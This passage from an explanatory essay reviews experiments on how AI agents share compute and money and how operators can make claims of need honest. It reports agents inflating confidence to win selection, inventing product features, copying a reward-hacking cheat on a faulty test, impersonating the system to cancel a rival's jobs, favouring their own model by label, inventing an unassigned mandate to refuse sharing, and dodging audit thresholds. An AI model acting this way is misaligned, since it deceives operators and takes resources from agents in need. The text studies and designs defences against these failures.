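The cluster column measures how much holders gave, while the other two measure how often they gave, so the averages can only be compared roughly, by estimating the share of work holders gave up. A holder that gives away 12,000 units keeps enough for four and a half of its six batches, so it loses between a quarter and a third of its work, depending on whether half a batch has any value. If every gift were that size, holders would have given up between 20% and 27% of their work on average, about the same as on the cluster. A holder that gives away $1,987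 loses one item out of six, so the average loss in the budget experiment was only about 2%. By this estimate, holders were about as generous with capacity as with processor slots, but much less generous with money.

### Why did GPT-5.5 give capacity but not money?

GPT-5.5 gave capacity in 95% of capacity sessions and money in 3% of budget sessions. The size of the sacrifice doesn't explain the difference, because giving money meant losing fewer finished tasks. After a transfer of $1,987, the holder is $1,850 short of what its list costs, but every item costs at least $1,875, so it only has to drop one. The requester then gets eight items. In the capacity experiment, the holder loses up to two batches by making the usual gift, and the requester can run twelve.

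The instructions are a better explanation. In the capacity experiment, the researchers told the holder to "do what the situation calls for". Its notes mentioned only that the capacity was for the current period and that nobody would replenish it. In the budget experiment, they told the holder to "complete your assigned purchasing task end to end" and warned both desks that any money they moved would no longer be available for their own assigned items. GPT-5.5 took this literally. In one session it repeatedly refused, updating its figures each time and saying that a transfer would prevent it "from completing its required list".

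An AI agent's instructions determine what it needs for its task, and therefore what it can spare. The budget holder had to buy six items, which left it with a surplus of $137, and the need-based rules required nothing more of it. The capacity holder's instructions did not require it to run all six batches. GPT-5.5 could therefore have followed the same rule in both experiments, finishing whatever its instructions required and sharing the rest.

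Gemini, Grok and Kimi also gave far less often in the budget experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 changed much less, from 36% to 26%. One Opus holder that refused to share capacity said it had completed its "mandate to clear Cedar's backlog" (Cedar was its service), although nobody had given it that mandate. If Opus often assumes it must finish all the work in front of it, explicitly telling it to do so will make little difference. The researchers also set Opus to reason at greater length, an option their software didn't offer for the other models, and they think this may partly explain why it gave so little capacity.

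The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the instructions caused the different results. Batches of tests are largely interchangeable, but a department might reasonably prefer a set of desk chairs to pens, tape and paper clips. If price is a guide to value, replacing the $1,875 chairs with $1,987 of small supplies gains the department only $112 in value. The warning about moving money may also have discouraged gifts by itself. A proper test would repeat the capacity experiment with one change, an added instruction to complete the assigned task.

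The explanation fits the cluster, where the researchers also set no task and holders gave up about as much of their work as in the capacity experiment. If it is right, an operator can influence how much its agents share by making clear which parts of a task are optional, without mentioning sharing. The explanation doesn't cover whether an agent has permission to give anything away.

### Agents that seldom ask seldom receive

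On the cluster, Grok asked for help in 23% of its sessions as requester, while the other models asked in 86% to 100% of theirs. Holders gave Grok an average of 9.9% of their jobs, compared with 21% to 28% for each of the other models. Grok also received the least in the other two experiments, getting capacity in 63% of sessions and money in 2%.

The holders could see Grok's jobs stuck in the queue, but they rarely helped unless it asked. This matches the need-based rules, which require a holder to respond to requests but not to look for people in trouble. An agent can therefore lose the protection of need-based sharing by not asking. Some of the poorest participants in the African experiment on public applications lost out this way, probably from embarrassment. It is unclear why Grok asks so rarely, but its operator could instruct it to ask when it is short.

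As a holder, Grok gave up 3.7% of its jobs to another Grok and between 30% and 53% to the other models. This gap may only reflect Grok's silence, since two Groks seldom discuss the problem, rather than a bias against other Groks.

Agents that ask for resources don't always receive them. In the capacity experiment, Grok requesters asked Opus holders in at least 16 of 20 sessions and received something in three. The way an agent asks may matter. Kimi received gifts of money most often, in 20.5% of sessions, and Cassel and colleagues suggest this could be because some models supported their requests with calculations while others made one-line demands. In one session, an Opus holder thought a gift would mean giving up the first-aid supplies on its list. The requester, another Opus, pointed out that the holder could drop the desk chairs instead. The holder admitted its mistake and sent the money.

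### How the requester's name changed the answer

Opus was more generous to other copies of Opus than to the other four models. It gave capacity in 75% of sessions with copies of itself and 26% of sessions with the other models combined. It gave money in 45% and 21% of those sessions, respectively. It might have been responding to the name it saw or to the way Opus requesters behaved.

To separate these possibilities, the researchers ran 320 more budget sessions. The holder was always Opus, and the requester was either Opus or GPT-5.5. The researchers told the holder which of the two was asking, but named the wrong one in half the sessions. The requester always saw its own real name, so the false label couldn't change how it behaved. The table shows how often the holder gave.

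| Requester's real model | Holder saw "Claude Opus 4.8" | Holder saw "GPT-5.5" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 26.3% |

Requesters labeled Claude received money in 55.0% of sessions, compared with 20.6% for those labeled GPT-5.5. The requester's actual model made no detectable difference, with Opus receiving money in 36.9% of sessions and GPT-5.5 in 38.8%.

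Treating the two names differently conflicts with both need-based and reciprocity-based sharing, because the requester's need, what the holder would give up by helping, and the agents' lack of shared history were the same under either name.

The holder's explanations also changed with the label. When it gave to a requester with the Claude label, it called the gift efficient in 76% of sessions. When it refused a requester with another label, it usually said that it had to focus on its own task. The trade-off was the same whatever the label, so these explanations are poor evidence of the rule Opus was following. In a repeat of the experiment with pairs of Opus agents, the other agent's identity appeared in summaries of the holder's reasoning in half of the sessions. In the main experiment, the researchers could see only what the holder wrote openly, and it never gave identity as a reason there.

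Not all models favour agents running the same model. Across all five models, holders gave money to their own model in 13.5% of sessions and to other models in 11.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers swapped labels only for Opus, so it is unknown how much the labels affect the other models.

An agent may have a strategic reason to favour a similar agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. A player who expects the other to reason exactly as it does may cooperate, since the other will then probably cooperate too. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving nine models a score for how similar their partner was. Six models always defected at a score of 0%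 and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change coming as the score rose to between 60% and 80%. They mostly justified cooperation as in their own interest. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, but it never cooperated at higher scores.

This reasoning doesn't fit the budget experiment very well, because the requester had no money and therefore faced no similar choice. At most, an Opus agent holding the money could reason that another Opus would have helped it if their positions had been reversed. That would resemble a need-based partnership among copies of one model, but there is no direct evidence that Opus reasoned this way.

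### Do language models return favours?

None of the three experiments can show whether AI agents reciprocate. The requesters had nothing to give back and the pairs had no earlier or later dealings, so no holder had to decide whether to help an agent that had refused it before or owed it something. The experiments also don't show how holders treat needs they can't check, because holders could see the queue, the capacity and the purchasing lists. The evidence on reciprocity comes mainly from simple games.

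*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) is an early study with mixed results. Groups of 12 agents played a donor game. In each round, one agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice the amount given. No two agents met again, so a giver could hope for a return only if other agents learned of its generosity and rewarded it, which is called indirect reciprocity. Donors could see what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, and a little about earlier donors in the chain. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before devising their own.

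Over ten such generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, while those on GPT-4o became less generous and those on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. Even with Claude, generosity grew in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away at least 50% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. The researchers suspect that a group needs a certain amount of generosity at the start, or everyone ends up refusing. The insurance models likewise predict that refusing every request is stable among self-interested households.

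These models are long out of date. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer ones, telling each to maximise its own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. When agents played only once, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then changed the conditions to make cooperation worthwhile. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates.

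| Condition | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|
| One game only | 7% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| New partner each round, whose recent moves are visible | 32% |
| New partner each round, with the moves of its earlier partners also visible | 23% |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% |
| Contracts that pay agents to cooperate | 80% |

Agents playing with the same partner had an 80% chance of another round after each round, so they could expect four more. In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperative partner gained one point immediately but lost one point in every later round if the partner retaliated. Cooperation was clearly the better choice, but agents achieved just over half of the possible gain. When the researchers simulated users abandoning the less successful models, this share rose to 99%, because the models that did well with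 a regular partner were those that could sustain cooperation.

Most agents in these tests used their partners' records to avoid defectors and hardly at all to reward generosity. When partners changed each round, agents cooperated less with those that had just cooperated than with newcomers that had no record. They refused to cooperate with defectors 80% to 100% of the time. Agents sometimes gave reciprocity as a reason when they had a regular partner, but not when partners changed.

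Agents seem to make better use of reputation when others pass judgement in words. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied a similar donation game in which no pair met twice and agents alternated between giving and receiving. Suppose that a gift costs the giver c and is worth b to the recipient, and let d again be the weight an agent puts on the next period. If one refusal would end all future help, giving pays when

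d ≥ c/b

because the agent pays c now and receives b a period later. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, d has to be at least 0.5. The condition applies only if others find out about refusals. When nobody except the two agents involved knew what had happened, the four reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem before answering) never gave anything. When each recipient could publicly praise or criticise the giver, they gave between 69% and 100% of the time.

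When the agents knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with this gossip, as theory predicts for self-interested agents. Some of the simpler chat models kept giving although it no longer benefited them. The reasoning models therefore behaved much like the self-interested households in the insurance models, giving only when a refusal would lose them future help.

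Another test by Zhu and colleagues may help explain why reputation worked so much better in their study than in *CoopEval*, though the two aren't strictly comparable. When they replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 and didn't tell agents what the numbers meant, giving dropped sharply. The agents in *CoopEval* similarly saw only lists of past moves and had to decide for themselves whether a defection was selfish or a fair punishment.

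In other experiments, agents' behavior barely responded to what their partners did. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a game about preventing a shared loss. Six players each start with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool doesn't reach 120, everyone may lose whatever they have left, with a probability that the researchers varied from zero to one.

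Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share, 20 units, at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, which wasted money. The researchers then placed each model with five scripted partners who never contributed, so that the group couldn't reach the target. A reciprocator or a selfish player would have stopped paying, but none of the models consistently did, which makes such agents pleasant partners but easy to exploit. When asked, several could correctly work out which strategy earned more, but they still hardly changed what they contributed.

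*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares agents directly with people. Participants chose among nine levels of risk and reward, first alone and then with a partner. Both people and agents compromised, as cautious participants took more risk and bold ones took less. People also reciprocated, but any reciprocity among agents was too small to distinguish from zero.

Instructions can produce reciprocity where agents don't show it on their own. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, which was divided in proportion to their bids. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents, selfish play leads both to bid 0.5, and each gets half the resource and a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but makes a profit of 0.9. Either could then raise its own profit to about 1.2 by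 bidding around 0.35.

Agents that the researchers told to think only about the current round settled on the selfish bids. In another version, the researchers told the agents that the game would last ten rounds, explained the advantage of low bids, and advised them to match a low bidder and punish a high one. These agents lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint result. Because the prompt supplied the reciprocal strategy, this shows that a language model can follow one but is little evidence that it has one of its own. Low bids also reduce the income of whoever sells the resource, and the seller might consider this cooperation collusion.

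An agent can also fail to help when it would lose nothing by helping and has no reciprocity-based reason to refuse. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents lost nothing by helping and were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information that others needed, although they gained nothing by doing so. Operators shouldn't assume that an agent that refuses a request has weighed what it would gain or lose by helping.

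In most of these games, a gift is worth the same to a rich recipient as to one that is nearly ruined. They therefore test only how agents respond to a partner's history, while the experiments of Cassel and colleagues test only how agents respond to need. To find out which norm an AI agent follows, researchers would have to test both together, for example by having the agent choose between a requester in serious need that had refused to help before and one that had always helped but needed little.

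### When similar agents make the same choice

Agents can also waste a shared resource even when none of them is selfish or refuses a request. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity for requests. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

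Each agent may well have needed the processing time it asked for, but the agents did damage by asking so often. A request to a computer system uses some of the system's capacity, whereas herders can ask for cattle without using any up. The need-based rules limit only when an agent may ask and how much it may ask for. Among AI agents, they also need to limit how many times an agent may repeat a request.

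Anthropic attributes this kind of failure to conformity. Agents that run on the same model and face the same situation tend to do the same thing, even when they have many options. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy and then defected simultaneously.

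Ezaki and colleagues studied the problem more precisely with their two servers, one that can process six jobs a round and one that can process two. The larger server had been out of service, and the status report was too old to show that it was working again. Nine agents each had one job and one last chance to submit it. The researchers showed all nine a record of a successful request to the larger server, which proved that it had recovered.

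The nine agents could have completed eight jobs if at least six had chosen the larger server and at least two the smaller. With four of the five models, nearly all the agents that made a valid choice picked the larger server, which processed six jobs while the smaller one sat idle. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent most of its requests to the smaller server and completed only 4.9 jobs on average.

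Each agent was trying to finish its own job, but the agents' choices didn't serve even that aim. If the other eight all choose the larger server, an agent that joins them has a six in nine chance of success, while one that picks the smaller server is certain to succeed. The problem was that all nine had the same information and couldn't see what the others were choosing. Even if each had chosen at random with the best possible odds, about 74% for the larger server, they would have completed only 7.4 jobs on average. Telling the agents how many were competing didn't solve the problem.

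A small difference between the agents sometimes had an effect. In a further test, the researchers gave each agent a number without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed out of a possible eight.

| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
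| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Across all groups combined, agents chose the larger server about as often with different numbers as with the same one. But with different numbers, agents in the same group no longer all acted alike. The numbers had almost no effect on two other models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

Similarity between agents can therefore help or hurt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players do best jointly when they make the same choice, so knowing that a partner thinks the same way can help. With the two servers, agents do best when they choose differently, so thinking alike hurts. Sharing to cover bad luck is more like the server problem, because one agent has to hold back while another takes what it needs.

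Explicit rules can create the necessary differences between agents, but a rule that covers only some agents can make results worse. When the researchers told agents with low numbers to use the smaller server and left the rest free to choose, Haiku's groups improved from 6.0 completed jobs to 7.3. Luna's fell from about 6.3 to 5.3 because many of the agents that were free to choose also chose the smaller server. When the researchers assigned every agent to a server by its number, Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed about 7.5 jobs, while Luna did no better than under the partial rule.

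## Do AI agents exaggerate their needs, and what makes honest reports pay?

In Cassel and colleagues' resource experiments, the holder could look up the requester's queue or purchasing list, but often a holder has only the request as evidence of need. Writing a request takes an AI agent almost no effort, so if requests bring resources, an agent that already has enough has as much reason to send one as an agent in need.

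Suppose one agent in five is in need. If only those agents ask for help, every request is genuine, but if everyone asks, only one request in five is, and the agent holding the resources learns nothing from a request. A holder that helps only when need is at least 30% likely will then refuse everybody, and the needy lose their protection because the others asked too. If only a quarter of the comfortable agents ask, half of all requests are genuine and the holder still helps. It stops helping once more than about 58% of the comfortable agents ask.

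Agents can also exaggerate how much they need. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) models a planner that allocates resources according to reported demand, and finds that agents gain most from exaggerating when resources are moderately scarce. They gain less when resources are very scarce, because the planner limits even the largest claims, and when resources are plentiful, because honest agents already get all they want.

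### Evidence that language models exaggerate

The most direct evidence concerns reports of relevance. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six agents find web material for each of 200 queries. Each agent rated its confidence that its material was relevant from 0 to 1, and the system selected the two most confident agents. The researchers held the material and each agent's initial confidence fixed, then asked for a final rating. Agents reported confidence 0.218 higher on average when told that selection brought a benefit than when simply asked again. Among agents whose initial confidence put them below the cutoff, 95.8% reported enough to cross it when told of the benefit, while none did when simply asked again.

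We can only infer that agents would exaggerate need in the same way, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test claims about deadlines or token budgets. The incentive is the same, since a higher number brings something scarce. Claims about need may be harder to verify than claims about relevance. Someone can check whether a document was relevant even if nobody used it, but once an agent has received a processor slot and finished on time, nobody can observe whether it would have missed its deadline without the slot.

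Asking agents to be honest doesn't solve the problem. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had four older language models write product listings in a simulated market. Despite an instruction to be honest, the models invented product features at rates of 63% to 80% when under pressure to outsell rivals. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied agents competing for cheap processor time, among other situations, and also found that warnings often failed when agents still benefited from exploiting others.

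*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested whether agents working for a company would deceive users about something the agents knew the users were owed. Deception varied substantially across eighteen models, and training for honesty reduced it. An operator can therefore choose more honest models or train its own agents for honesty, but a resource holder usually can't tell how honest a stranger's agent is.

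Some agents also lie when lying doesn't help them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents ranked the partners they wanted, and a fixed rule then matched them. Agents that misreported did better under one rule but often did worse under another. A rule that makes honesty the best strategy may therefore not produce honest reports if agents can't work out that honesty is best for them.

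### How holders respond to distress

An agent asking for help may gain more by changing its tone than by changing the figures it reports. In an experiment by Cassel and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had about 12 minutes left and needed all of them for its own task. Another agent, working on a mathematical proof, then sent it a message, and Opus could either reply or continue its own work. The researchers kept the proof the same and varied how much distress the message expressed, with 150 decisions at each level of distress.

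| Distress in the message | How often Opus replied |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
| Mild | 0% |
| Moderate | 0.7% |
| High | 94.7% |
| Extreme | 100% |

The jump between moderate and high is remarkable because a separate model rated those two messages equally distressed. In the moderate message, the agent said it was regrouping, while in the high one it said it had been stuck for hours and doubted it could finish. The second message therefore describes a greater need as well as stronger feelings, and the test can't show which of the two persuaded Opus. Either way, an agent in no trouble could have written the same message without giving anything up.

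Constant complaints seem to work less well. In a longer experiment, agents shared a forum while one of them struggled with a proof. As the struggling agent, Grok posted 6,730 messages over 80 sessions with other models and received comfort or praise in only one session. One agent that read its posts dismissed them as disruptive. This may be a small example of claims losing value through overuse, but what Grok wrote may have mattered as much as how often it wrote.

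A few requesters on the shared cluster impersonated the system to make the holder cancel its jobs. The holders generally recognised that these messages came from the other agent. Some agents also tried to cancel or change each other's jobs directly, but the scheduler's permissions blocked every attempt. Operators can use such permissions to protect a holder that might believe a false message.

### How cheating spreads

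An agent that sees others benefit from false claims may start making them too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade the only kind of code that could pass it. When a shared record of teammates' work contained only honest attempts, 4% of agents cheated. When it contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% did.

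When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell only from 96% to 68%. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

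Although these were coding tests rather than requests for help, a comfortable agent is in a similar position to the programmers because it can't get the resource honestly. If the similarity holds, publishing a list of granted requests could teach agents which exaggerations work. That risk is another reason to publish only what holders can spare. Warnings from honest agents can slow the spread of cheating. In Vaid's networks, three rounds after the first cheat appeared, 30% of agents were cheating when honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings.

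### Scoring what agents report

One way to encourage honesty is to compare each report with what later happens. Suppose an agent reports the probability that its contribution will be useful, and the operator later records 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The operator then charges h times the square of the difference. An agent that believes the probability is 0.6 but reports 0.6 + e has an expected charge of

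h(0.24 + e²)

An honest agent would also owe 0.24h on average, so exaggerating by e adds h·e² to the average amount owed. If the agent cares only about its score, it should report exactly what it believes.

Honesty is harder to secure when a report can also win the agent something. Suppose that selection is worth 10, h is 100 and the cutoff is 0.7. An agent at 0.6 has to exaggerate by 0.1, so it loses 1 and gains 10. Any agent less than about 0.32 below the cutoff benefits from exaggerating. Raising h to 1,000 makes an exaggeration of 0.1 break even, but an agent that is 0.05 short still loses only 2.5 to gain 10. Zhou and colleagues prove that no finite h completely removes the incentive to exaggerate, because the loss from a small exaggeration shrinks towards zero while the prize stays the same size.

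When the researchers added such a score to their test, agents raised their confidence by only 0.070, but 51.6% of those below the cutoff crossed it. In this test, selection was worth 1 and h was 1, so any exaggeration that got an agent selected raised its payoff. The agents were therefore more honest than payoff-maximizing agents would have been.

The first improvement is compensated scoring, in which the operator charges selected agents exactly what selection is worth to them, so only the score affects their payoff. Zhou and colleagues also tested a method that adds a credit for how useful the agent's contribution proves and a charge for displacing others. Suppose two agents compete for one place and honestly rate their contributions at 0.6 and 0.7. If the first claims 0.8 and takes the place, it can expect a credit of 0.6 but must pay 0.7 for what the second would have contributed. It loses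 0.1 on average, on top of the penalty for a bad report. The displacement charge matters most when the agents are close. An agent that is 0.01 short loses 0.01 by displacing the other, whereas the squared penalty with h = 1 is 0.0001.

The researchers tested these methods by giving agents a calculator that showed the expected payoff of every possible report, then letting the agents choose which report to make.

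| Method, with calculator | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it |
|---|---|
| Plain scoring | 75.3% |
| Compensated scoring | 2.1% |
| Compensated scoring with credit and displacement charge | 0.8% |

The results without a calculator aren't directly comparable. The displacement charge also did worse in one respect, as agents' reports led to exactly the right selection for 85.5% of queries with it, compared with 92.5% with compensated scoring alone.

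These methods depend on the operator knowing how much being selected is worth to an agent. In simulations of perfectly calculating agents, a 5% error in that figure reduced the share of correct selections from 100% to about 15% under compensated scoring, and to 46.5% with the displacement charge. This is a serious obstacle for claims of need, because the value of the help to the requester is more or less what the operator is trying to find out.

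Charging a successful requester only for what others lose avoids this problem, as it does in some auctions. If the next agent in line would have got 6 units of value from a slot, the requester pays 6, however much the requester values the slot. But an agent in need may have nothing to pay with, and help it pays for isn't a need-based gift. The operator could charge points instead, but points deter exaggeration only if they affect something the agent cares about later, so the agent's balance has to carry over between sessions. Scoring also needs verifiable outcomes. Zhou and colleagues don't claim their method works against agents that collude, and copies under one operator easily might.

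### How often to audit

An operator can also let agents make claims freely and investigate some of them. Let g be what an agent gains from a false claim, F the penalty if an audit exposes it, and p the probability of an audit. Assume that an exposed agent also loses the gain. Lying doesn't pay if

(1 − p)g ≤ pF

which rearranges to

p ≥ g/(g + F)

With g = 10 and F = 40, the operator must audit at least 20% of claims. At that rate, a liar has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 40, so the expected gain from lying is zero.

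An auditor can take back unused tokens but not processor time that an agent has already used. If the agent keeps the gain even when caught, the audit rate p must be at least g/F (25% in the example) to remove the incentive to lie. The table gives the lowest sufficient audit rate when the gain from lying is 10.

| Penalty | If the auditor recovers the gain | If the gain is already spent |
|---|---|---|
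| 0 | 100% | No rate is enough |
| 10 | 50% | 100% |
| 40 | 20% | 25% |
| 90 | 10% | 11% |
| 990 | 1% | 1% |

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that rare audits with large fines worked poorly in training, even though the table suggests that an operator could save effort by auditing 1% of claims and imposing an enormous penalty. They trained a small language model to please an automated grader with known blind spots, and fined it when an audit showed that an answer's score exceeded its real quality. They kept the expected fine constant, so the fine was ten times as large at a 2% audit rate as at a 20% rate. Judges preferred the answers of models trained with frequent, mild audits. Rare, severe audits produced answers hardly better than no audits. The researchers attribute part of the difference to rare large fines making the training signal erratic. A finished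 model that can read the rules might respond differently, but an agent that learns from experience may never be penalized if only 1% of its claims are audited.

Severe penalties are also a poor fit for a system meant to protect agents from ruin. Suppose that audits wrongly condemn 5% of the honest agents they examine. With 20% audits and a penalty of 40, an honest requester loses an average of 0.5 per claim to such mistakes. With 1% audits and a penalty of 990, the average is still 0.5, but it comes from rare losses of 1,000, which might deter a cautious agent in real need from asking.

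If only the largest claims are audited, agents can learn to stay just below the threshold. Wang and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this in training, where about 3.7% more answers than expected fell just under the level that triggered an audit. The excess was close to zero when audits were random, though the difference could still be chance. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a related problem with agents' explanations of their decisions. When the chance of an audit depended on what an agent reported, agents left out factors that had influenced them. In a simulation with a perfectly rational agent, a minimum audit rate for all reports restored honesty. Operators who want to examine large requests more closely should therefore give every small one some chance of an audit too.

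Very low audit rates also make payments erratic. Zhou and colleagues scaled up the scores of audited agents to make up for those they didn't audit, which kept the average incentive the same. But when they audited each agent with a probability of 10%, payments varied 15 to 30 times as much as under full auditing, and in more than half of the rounds they audited nobody.

Audits depend on accurate records. On the cluster, agents could rewrite their own jobs, so Cassel and colleagues compared each holder's finished jobs with a separate record of the scheduler's activity and checked that the requester's jobs had run properly. They discarded 46 of 500 sessions for failing one of the checks. Auditors of need would want similar records of deadlines, queues and token use that the agent can't edit. They may also need to examine the operator's instructions, because an operator that wants more than its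 share can give its agent a false deadline, which the agent then reports in good faith.

### Something to lose

Audits do little to deter lying when the penalty F is close to zero. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that sanctions on an agent have no effect when its operator discards it after one task. The penalty has to fall on something that lasts, such as the operator's account or a deposit. A deposit is the simplest choice for strangers. If an agent could gain 10 by lying and has deposited 40, a 20% audit rate is enough even if the agent never returns.

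Agents may still fabricate even when they are penalized for it. Yang and colleagues gave each seller in their market a reputation that fell when customers complained, and a lower reputation meant fewer sales. This penalty alone barely reduced fabrication. The researchers also tested adding a short note after each fall in reputation that asked the seller to reconsider what might have caused it, without mentioning honesty. Together, the penalty and the note reduced fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A general note sent at the same moments had almost no effect.

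Without memory, the sellers went back to inventing features once their reputations recovered. When the researchers kept the note in view for the rest of the run, the improvement lasted. So an operator that relies on reputation should make sure agents can see the consequences of their false claims and remember them in later sessions.

The same experiment shows a way to protect honest agents from mistaken complaints. Under a strong penalty that counted every complaint, honest sellers lost 9% of their sales. When the penalty ignored complaints up to the rate an honest seller would normally attract, they lost none. A penalty for exaggerated claims of need could likewise ignore small errors, such as a request for 10,000 tokens by an agent that turns out to need 9,000.

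### Making false claims expensive

Biologists have asked how a needy animal can convince another that its need is real. A standard model is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which John Maynard Smith introduced in 1991. It is named after an English soldier and poet who, as he lay dying, is said to have given his water to another wounded man because the man needed it more. In the game, the holder of a resource can give it to a requester whose need it can't see. Each has some stake in the other's survival, and the requester may send a signal that lowers its own chance of surviving.

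Suppose an AI agent holds a processor slot that is worth 5 to it, 20 to a needy requester and 6 to a comfortable one, and each agent gives the other's gains and losses half the weight of its own. The holder prefers to help a needy requester, because half of 20 is more than 5, and to refuse a comfortable one, because half of 6 is less. If one requester in five is needy, all of them ask and the holder can't tell them apart, the slot is worth 8.8 to the average requester. Half of that is 4.4, so the holder refuses them all.

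Now suppose that making a request reduces the requester's payoff. Before that reduction, asking is worth 3.5 to a comfortable requester, which gains 6 from the slot but subtracts half of the holder's loss, and 17.5 to a needy one. If the reduction is more than 3.5 and less than 17.5, only the needy will ask, and the holder can safely say yes.

This honesty burdens the needy every time. An agent that has run short of tokens has few to spare for proving it. And a distressed message isn't a costly signal when a language model writes it, because it takes no more effort than a calm one.

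A better signal of need would burden comfortable agents more than needy ones. For example, a pool could require any agent using a borrowed slot to pause all its optional work. An agent with only a required job left to run would lose nothing, while one that wanted the slot for extra searches would have to stop the searches it was already running. The scheduler would need to show which jobs were running, and someone would have to decide in advance which jobs counted as required, but the agent wouldn't need a reputation or a lasting identity.

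Agents with enough in common don't need to give something up to prove their need. If the slot were worth only 2 to a comfortable requester, it wouldn't ask even if asking required no sacrifice, because it counts half of the holder's loss, or 2.5, against its own gain. Two agents that care about each other's work as much as their own have no reason to deceive each other about need. An operator can therefore rely more on its own agents' unbacked claims of need, if it has given them a common goal instead of separate targets.

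### Checking before giving

If someone can verify a claim before the agent receives anything, the agent may gain nothing by lying, even without a penalty. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) studied how to give one object to one of several agents when payments are impossible and every check has a cost. Their solution is to name a favoured agent and a threshold in advance. If every other agent reports a value below the threshold, the favoured agent gets the object and nobody is checked. Otherwise, the agent with the highest report is checked and gets the object only if the report is true.

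Suppose a cluster has one spare slot, the favoured agent runs routine maintenance, and the threshold is 15. If the other agents report needs of 6, 9 and 12, maintenance gets the slot without any checks. If the agent with a need of 6 claims 20, the operator checks the claim and rejects it. Agents therefore can't win the slot by exaggerating, and the operator only has to check claims above the threshold.

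This suits short-lived AI agents well because it doesn't depend on meeting a liar again to punish it. It needs only reliable records and enough time to consult them, though time could be a problem if the requester's job takes three minutes. But a liar loses nothing by trying, so an agent could keep the checkers busy with thousands of false claims. A small deposit or a limit on repeated requests would discourage that.

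An operator that can check claims only after allocating the resource, and can't punish much, may do better to give some of it away by lottery. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, show that with many claimants, the best rule puts everyone above a threshold on a shortlist, adds a fraction of those below it, and picks a winner at random. With few claimants, the highest claim wins, but the rule limits how high or low a claim can be. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026) also recommends randomisation for large groups, but among those with middling claims.

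Giving agents with low needs some chance of winning a slot gives them a reason to be honest. Suppose a slot is worth 10 to one such agent, which has a 6% chance of winning if it tells the truth and a 10% chance if it exaggerates. Telling the truth is worth 0.6 to it on average. If the operator checks every winner and imposes a penalty of 4 for exaggerating, exaggeration is also worth 0.6 on average (10% of 6). A penalty of less than half the slot's value is therefore enough to remove the gain from lying, although the slot will sometimes go to an agent that could have done without it.

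## Should a shared compute pool remember who gave and who took?

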